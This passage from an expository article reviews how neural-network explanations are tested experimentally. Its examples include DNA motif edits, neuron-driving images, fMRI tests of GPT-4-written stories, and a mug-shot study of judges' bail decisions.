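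Such a test is most convincing when it measures something the network was not trained to predict. Li, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward trustworthy virtual cells*, warn that a model can look good just because it reproduces the one type of measurement it was trained on. They recommend checking predictions against other evidence, such as the appearance or survival of cells, which they say is "still not standard practice".

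### Why DNA and molecules suit this approach

These examples differ in how closely the laboratory experiment matches the change that researchers made in the model.

| Input | Change in the model | Change in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequence | Replace letters in a motif | Replace the same letters in a living cell |
| Molecule | Delete atoms until a small part remains | Give bacteria a different complete compound |
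| Protein levels | Replace one protein's value, as SHAP does | Silence a gene, after which other proteins also change |

Researchers can make exactly the same change to DNA in the model and in the cell, then compare the predicted and measured effects. If the effects disagree, the mismatch can't be due to a difference in what was changed. Matching the change is harder in chemistry. Chemists can often replace one group of atoms with another, but some of the altered compounds are unstable or impossible to make. Protein levels are the hardest to match because silencing a gene also changes other proteins, which an attribution method may hold fixed. Simulated gene deletions have the same problem.

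A prediction can be wrong even when scientists can make the edit needed to test it, as Enformer's errors about differences between people showed. The experiments with BPNet and ChromBPNet may have gone better partly because they destroyed or moved whole motifs. A motif occurs thousands of times in the training data, with different neighbors and at different distances, so a network has many chances to learn the motif's effects. Most of the variants behind Enformer's errors were outside any recognizable motif. The success of the motif experiments is therefore not a good reason to trust a network's prediction for an arbitrary mutation in a patient.

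### Successes, failures and selective publication

These teams edited few places. If a rule held at only 5% of the places where a network predicts it, a single test at a random place would still succeed one time in 20, so one success rules out very little. Three successes in three tests, as with the distances in the Hippo study, would exclude rates below about 37% with 95% confidence.

Even these figures are too favorable, because they are calculated as if the researchers had picked places at random. Avsec and colleagues chose theirs because it had both motifs and a visible periodic pattern of Nanog binding. Making three cell lines with the same edit shows that the result is repeatable at that place, but doesn't show that it holds elsewhere. The DNA studies are also not fully independent, because they share a laboratory and most of their methods, and two of them edited the same enhancer.

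Failed experiments are less likely to be published, which can make the approach look more reliable than it is. Suppose researchers test 100 hypotheses from neural networks, of which 20 are true. If their experiments detect 80% of the true ones and wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones, they will get 16 correct confirmations and 4 false ones. If they publish only these, readers will see 20 successes in 20 attempts, although 80 experiments failed and a fifth of the published findings are wrong.

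Nobody knows how close this is to the real situation, because there is no register of hypotheses that came from networks and failed in the laboratory. The antibiotic study is more informative than most here because it reports how many compounds the team tested, not just the ones that worked.

Laboratories could test a network's predictions more fairly without much new technology. They could choose places to edit at random from all of its predictions, including those of no effect, publish the list in advance, and report every result. If 17 of 20 predictions tested this way were correct, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 62% to 97%. That is still wide, but it would apply to the network's predictions in general instead of the few that researchers found most promising.

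## Tests on brains and human judgment

An experimenter can show a person or animal exactly the same picture or story that a network received, so experiments on perception share the main advantage of DNA editing. It is harder to tell which property of the picture or story caused the response.

### Pictures designed for a neuron

In 2019 two groups used neural networks to design pictures for particular neurons. Each group recorded neurons while an animal looked at many pictures, and built a model f that predicted a neuron's response to any picture x. They then looked for the picture with the highest predicted response:

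$$x^* = \arg\max_x f(x)$$

A computer finds it by starting with some picture and repeatedly changing the pixels in whatever direction raises f. The researchers then showed the finished pictures to the animals.

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo, in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, used synthesized pictures to push neurons in the monkey visual area V4 beyond the activity that natural pictures produced. Walker, Sinz and colleagues, in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, designed pictures that drove neurons in the first visual area of the mouse cortex better than control pictures did. These pictures had more complex shapes than the simple striped patches that neuroscientists commonly thought such neurons respond to best.

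These experiments intervene on the brain, but they show that researchers can control a response, not why it occurs. Suppose the best picture for a neuron contains a curved red edge on a dark background. The picture might work because of the curve, the color or the contrast, or only because all three appear together. To explain the response, researchers need to describe what triggers it, such as "curved edges", and test that description on varied pictures with curved edges and on matching pictures that lack only the curve. A correct explanation can also give poor control if the feature it names is one of many that affect the neuron.

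### Labels tested with new stories

Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, tried to get an explanation as well as control. *Nature Neuroscience* accepted the paper in 2026. The team used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity by a few seconds. A scanner divides the brain into small volumes called voxels, which here were cubes 2.6 millimeters wide. The method works like this:

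1. Three people listen to about 20 hours of stories in the scanner.
2. For each voxel, the researchers fit a linear formula that predicts its response from a language model's internal activity as it processes the same words.
3. They run the formula on a large catalog of phrases of one to three words. GPT-4 sums up the phrases with the highest predictions in a few possible labels, such as "food preparation".
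4. GPT-4 writes short texts to fit each label, and the researchers keep the label whose texts get the highest predicted response.
5. GPT-4 writes new stories in which each paragraph concentrates on one voxel's label.
6. The same three people read these stories in the scanner.

To score voxel v, the researchers compared its average response during its own paragraph with its average response during the other paragraphs:

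$$d_v = \bar r_{v,v} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq v} \bar r_{v,j}$$

Here r̄ᵥⱼ is the average response of voxel v during the paragraph written for voxel j, and n is the number of paragraphs.

The researchers tested 17 voxels in each person, and these were far from a random sample. They labeled 500 voxels per person whose responses the formulas predicted well. They then fitted a second set of formulas using a different language model, and called a voxel stable if its two formulas gave similar predictions for the same phrases. They hand-picked 17 voxels with varied labels from the 40 most stable.

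Of the 51 voxels, 41 responded more to their own paragraph than to the others. The average increase over all 51 was 0.198 standard deviations, and it was statistically significant in each person. A voxel with a useless label would still show an increase about half the time, so the ten voxels that showed none suggest that about ten others increased by chance. That leaves roughly 31 voxels, or 60%, whose responses the stories increased.

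The effect is also small. If the readings follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.198 standard deviations takes the average from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. But fMRI is noisy, so Antonello and colleagues estimated how large a rise they could have hoped for. This ceiling was between 0.4 and 0.7 for most voxels. They calculated it for the person who had read the most stories, and some of that person's results show how much the voxels varied:

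| Label | Measured rise | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | 0.79 | 1.20 |
| Food preparation | 0.60 | 1.24 |
| Locations | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| Birthdays | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Hair and clothing | −0.10 | 0.44 |
| Surprise | −0.14 | 0.47 |
| Average of all 17 voxels | 0.26 | 0.53 |

The ceiling is rough, since the birthday voxel and three others exceeded their ceilings. It also depends on the cap that the researchers put on the formulas' most extreme predictions. The table uses the lowest cap they tried, and with the highest, the average ceiling was 0.83. The stories therefore achieved between a third and a half of what seemed possible for this person.

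When voxels did not respond as predicted, the paragraphs still matched their labels and the formulas still predicted high responses. The researchers therefore concluded that some formulas were wrong about the brain, even though they had predicted earlier scans well. The more stable voxels were more likely to respond as predicted, which gives other laboratories an easy way to decide which labels to test first. However, both formulas came from the same scans, so they could share an error from those scans.

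The team also tried to control brain activity without using labels. In one attempt, they directly adjusted a language model's internal activity so that it would write text with a high predicted response. Large adjustments made the model repeat itself, and even the formulas predicted a weaker response to this text than to the stories written from labels. In another attempt, they tried to produce a checkerboard pattern of activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The text was hard to follow and did not reliably produce the pattern. So for stories, readable labels also worked better for control, perhaps because they kept the text natural.

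### Why a successful label may not be the only one

The test is an intervention because the researchers chose what participants read. If a voxel reliably responds more to paragraphs about food preparation, then something about those paragraphs raises its activity, but that doesn't mean the voxel is specialized for food preparation.

One reason is that a voxel may respond to several unrelated things. A voxel that responds equally to food and to numbers would pass a test of "food preparation" without revealing its response to numbers. To check for such mixed responses, the team predicted each voxel's activity from the answer to a single yes-or-no question about the text, choosing the best of 606 questions. These predictions correlated with the scans only about half as well as the full formulas' predictions did, and the full formula did better for 79% of voxels. The researchers also tried giving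 some voxels two labels, but usually only one worked.

A label can also be too narrow. Antonello and colleagues doubt that any part of the cortex is specifically for birthdays, and think the voxel with this label may respond to social gatherings in general. Both hypotheses predict the voxel's response to rise during a paragraph about a birthday party. A paragraph about a funeral, or about somebody filling in their date of birth on a form, would distinguish them.

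Finally, each paragraph tested specific phrases as well as the label, because the researchers asked GPT-4 to include some of the phrases that had produced the highest predictions. Other voxels with the same label rose by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.19 for the targeted voxels, and the researchers think the phrases may account for this difference. Sanchez and Yu add that a language model may oversimplify the phrases when summarizing them, or invent a theme that isn't there. A useful control would be to have someone who hasn't seen the phrases write new paragraphs from the label.

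When the team wrote paragraphs that combined two unrelated labels, the voxels for both generally responded. This counts against the idea that the labels work only because they usually accompany something else, since a label that depended on its usual surroundings would probably have failed in an unusual mixture.

### Three place regions and "unappetizing foods"

The researchers next applied the method to whole regions of the brain. In one person, they tested eight known regions, and each responded to the stories written for it. Several labels matched what neuroscientists already believed about the regions, such as "body parts" for a region that responds to bodies.

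Three of the regions respond to places: RSC (short for retrosplenial cortex), OPA (occipital place area) and PPA (parahippocampal place area). Stories written for any one of them also activated the other two, so the team looked for labels that should raise one region's response while keeping the others low. In the person featured in the main text, this worked for RSC with "location names" and for PPA with "unappetizing foods", but the label for OPA, "spatial positioning and directions", still raised the response in all three. An appendix reports that all three labels worked in a second person. Microsoft Research's *Understanding the brain with AI-driven explanations and experiments* says the method "teased the three apart" but doesn't mention that this was true of only one of the two people.

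"Unappetizing foods" is a strange label for a region that responds to scenes, and the paper doesn't explain it. The reason may partly be that the label describes how PPA differs from other regions. Suppose street scenes raise PPA by 0.9 and the other two regions by 0.8, while unpleasant food raises PPA by 0.3 and the others not at all. Then the difference between regions is larger for food (0.3) than for streets (0.1), although PPA responds much more strongly to streets. The label would then mislead anyone who read it as a description of what PPA does.

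The instructions for the stories may also have contributed to the result. The researchers told GPT-4 to avoid specific place names in the food paragraphs, and RSC seems to respond to those names. It might not have responded to any paragraph without them. A useful follow-up would compare unappetizing food with delicious food and with unpleasant things that aren't food, excluding place names from all three. If PPA responds to both kinds of food, "unappetizing" is probably an accident of how GPT-4 summarized the phrases.

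The team also used the method to argue for a view held by many neuroscientists, that the regions of the brain's "language network" all do much the same thing. In two people, the researchers looked for text that would activate one of five such regions more than the others, and found none. The regions' responses to the stories were also more alike than those of most randomly chosen pairs of regions. But the search can miss real differences. It found text specific to OPA in one person but not in another, so its failure in the language network is fairly weak evidence that no such text exists.

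### New regions in the prefrontal cortex

Antonello and colleagues also looked for regions that nobody had described. They divided the prefrontal cortex of two people into hundreds of circular candidate regions, labeled each one and discarded those with a stability score below 0.6. They sorted the remaining labels into four common topics, wrote stories about those topics and scanned both people again.

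| Step | Person S02 | Person S03 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate regions | 582 | 535 |
| Stable enough to keep | 73 | 128 |
| Responded significantly to their own topic | 47 (64%) | 21 (16%) |

The four topics were one person recognizing or noticing another ("the guard spotted us"), dialogue, times of day and measurements. The regions that responded to each topic were in similar places in both people. This is encouraging because the researchers chose the regions using old scans and tested them with new ones.

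But these 68 successes should not be counted as separate discoveries, because many could come from the same few places. The paper gives the average size of a candidate as 1,019 voxels, or about 18 cubic centimeters. At that size, the 582 candidates in the first person would fill more than ten liters without overlap, several times the volume of a human brain. Unless the figure is a mistake, the candidates must overlap heavily. The success rates also differed a lot between the two people, so it is too early to assume that most people have these regions.

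### A readable model of brain responses

A 2025 study from the same group, *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*, builds the explanation into the model instead of extracting it afterward. A language model answers a fixed list of yes-or-no questions about each piece of text, such as whether it mentions a place, and a linear formula predicts brain activity from the answers. According to Microsoft's project page, a model using just 35 questions predicted brain responses better than existing models, including black-box ones.

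If this holds up, it supports Rudin's argument for models that people can read from the start. The weights would still describe associations. In ordinary stories, dialogue usually comes with people, emotions and relationships, so the weight on a question about dialogue can reflect one of the others. Story experiments can separate them. When the researchers had GPT-4 write about relationships without any dialogue or introspection, the pattern of brain activity differed from the patterns for dialogue and introspection.

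### Judges and mug shots

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or commit another crime. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, used a neural network to look for other influences on judges' decisions.

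They trained the network on 22,696 cases from one county in North Carolina to predict from the mug shot alone whether the judge had detained the defendant. On other defendants it reached an AUC of 0.625. Adding the charge, criminal record, age and sex raised the AUC to 0.780. Guessing scores 0.5, so the photograph alone provides about 45% (0.125/0.280) of the combined model's improvement over guessing. Judges detained the quarter of defendants with the highest predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. Race, skin color and the facial features that psychologists had already studied accounted for little of this difference.

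To find out what the network had learned, the researchers generated counterfactual images, using a second network that had learned to produce realistic mug shots. They started from an artificial face and gradually changed it in the direction that raised or lowered the predicted chance of detention. In one example this chance rose from 13% to 41%. They decided against a heat map of important pixels because it wouldn't show how a feature has to change to alter the prediction, and because one they tried on a network that estimates age highlighted almost the whole face.

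To avoid reading their own ideas into the faces, Ludwig and Mullainathan asked 54 people recruited online to interpret them. Each person saw 50 pairs of faces, guessed which face in each pair had the higher predicted chance of detention, and learned the answer after each guess. The guesses were hardly better than chance at first but reached 67% accuracy after 30 pairs. When the researchers asked what differed between the faces, nearly 40% of the participants described how well-groomed the person looked.

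The researchers then trained another network on detained and released defendants matched for grooming and skin tone, and repeated the procedure with new participants. About 22% of the comments described a heavier or fuller face. These levels of agreement are modest, but the same procedure had worked well on age, where the answer was known. When the faces differed in age, participants picked the older one 97.8% of the time, and 81.5% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair color.

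The two features then went through several tests:

| Test | Result | Did researchers change what judges saw? |
|---|---|---|
| Do other people's ratings of real mug shots match the network's predictions? | Yes, weakly | No |
| Do the ratings match judges' decisions? | Judges released well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants more often | No |
| Does the pattern hold in 19,009 cases set aside until a journal had accepted the article? | Yes | No |
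| Do randomly altered faces change decisions in a laboratory? | Yes | No, the participants were not judges |

Grooming accounted for about 2.5% of the variation in the network's predictions and heavy-facedness for 3.8%. Together with all the facial features known from earlier research, they accounted for only 27%. Most of what the network learned from the photographs has therefore not yet been identified.

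The associations with judges' decisions were larger than one might expect from these percentages. The detention rate differed by 5.5 percentage points between the most and least well-groomed quarters of defendants, and by 7 points between the most and least heavy-faced. By comparison, it differed by 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes. But after the researchers adjusted for the other facial features and for people's guesses about the judges, the association with grooming fell by about half and was no longer significant at the 5% level. The association with heavy-facedness hardly changed, so it is better supported.

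The set-aside cases are a good safeguard against chance findings, and *The Measurement Revolution* (2026) says both features held up on them. But these cases can't rule out a confounder. The judge's decision can't change a photograph taken before the hearing, but something else could affect both. For example, someone who resisted arrest may look disheveled in the photograph, and the judge may detain them because of the police report, which the network never received. The two features don't appear to be simple proxies for drug use, mental illness or poverty, but many other confounders are possible.

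Ludwig and Mullainathan also considered whether judges use faces as a reasonable clue to risk. For that to explain the judges' behavior, each unit of the network's prediction would have to correspond to about 1.14 units of rearrest risk, but among released defendants it corresponded to only 0.61. This suggests that judges are making a mistake, but nobody can observe how many detained defendants would have been rearrested if released. They also asked 15 people who work for a public defender or a legal aid society what influences judges. None mentioned any aspect of a defendant's appearance other than race until they had looked at photographs, so the hypotheses seem to be new even to people who know the courts.

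The laboratory experiment was a true intervention because the researchers randomly altered faces to look more or less well-groomed or heavy-faced. Participants saw one of these faces, read the defendant's charge and criminal record, and were more likely to "detain" people who looked less groomed or less heavy-faced. Random assignment rules out the police report as an explanation, but the participants were ordinary people making pretend decisions. The alterations may also have changed more than the named feature, for instance by making an unkempt person look older or ill.

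No experiment in the study intervened on judges, and the researchers say establishing causation is beyond its scope. Grooming would be fairly easy to test. A jail could offer randomly chosen defendants a shower, a razor and clean clothes before their hearings, then compare their detention rate with the other defendants' rate. Face shape is harder to change. Researchers could give real judges invented cases with altered photographs, but judges might decide differently when nobody's freedom is at stake.
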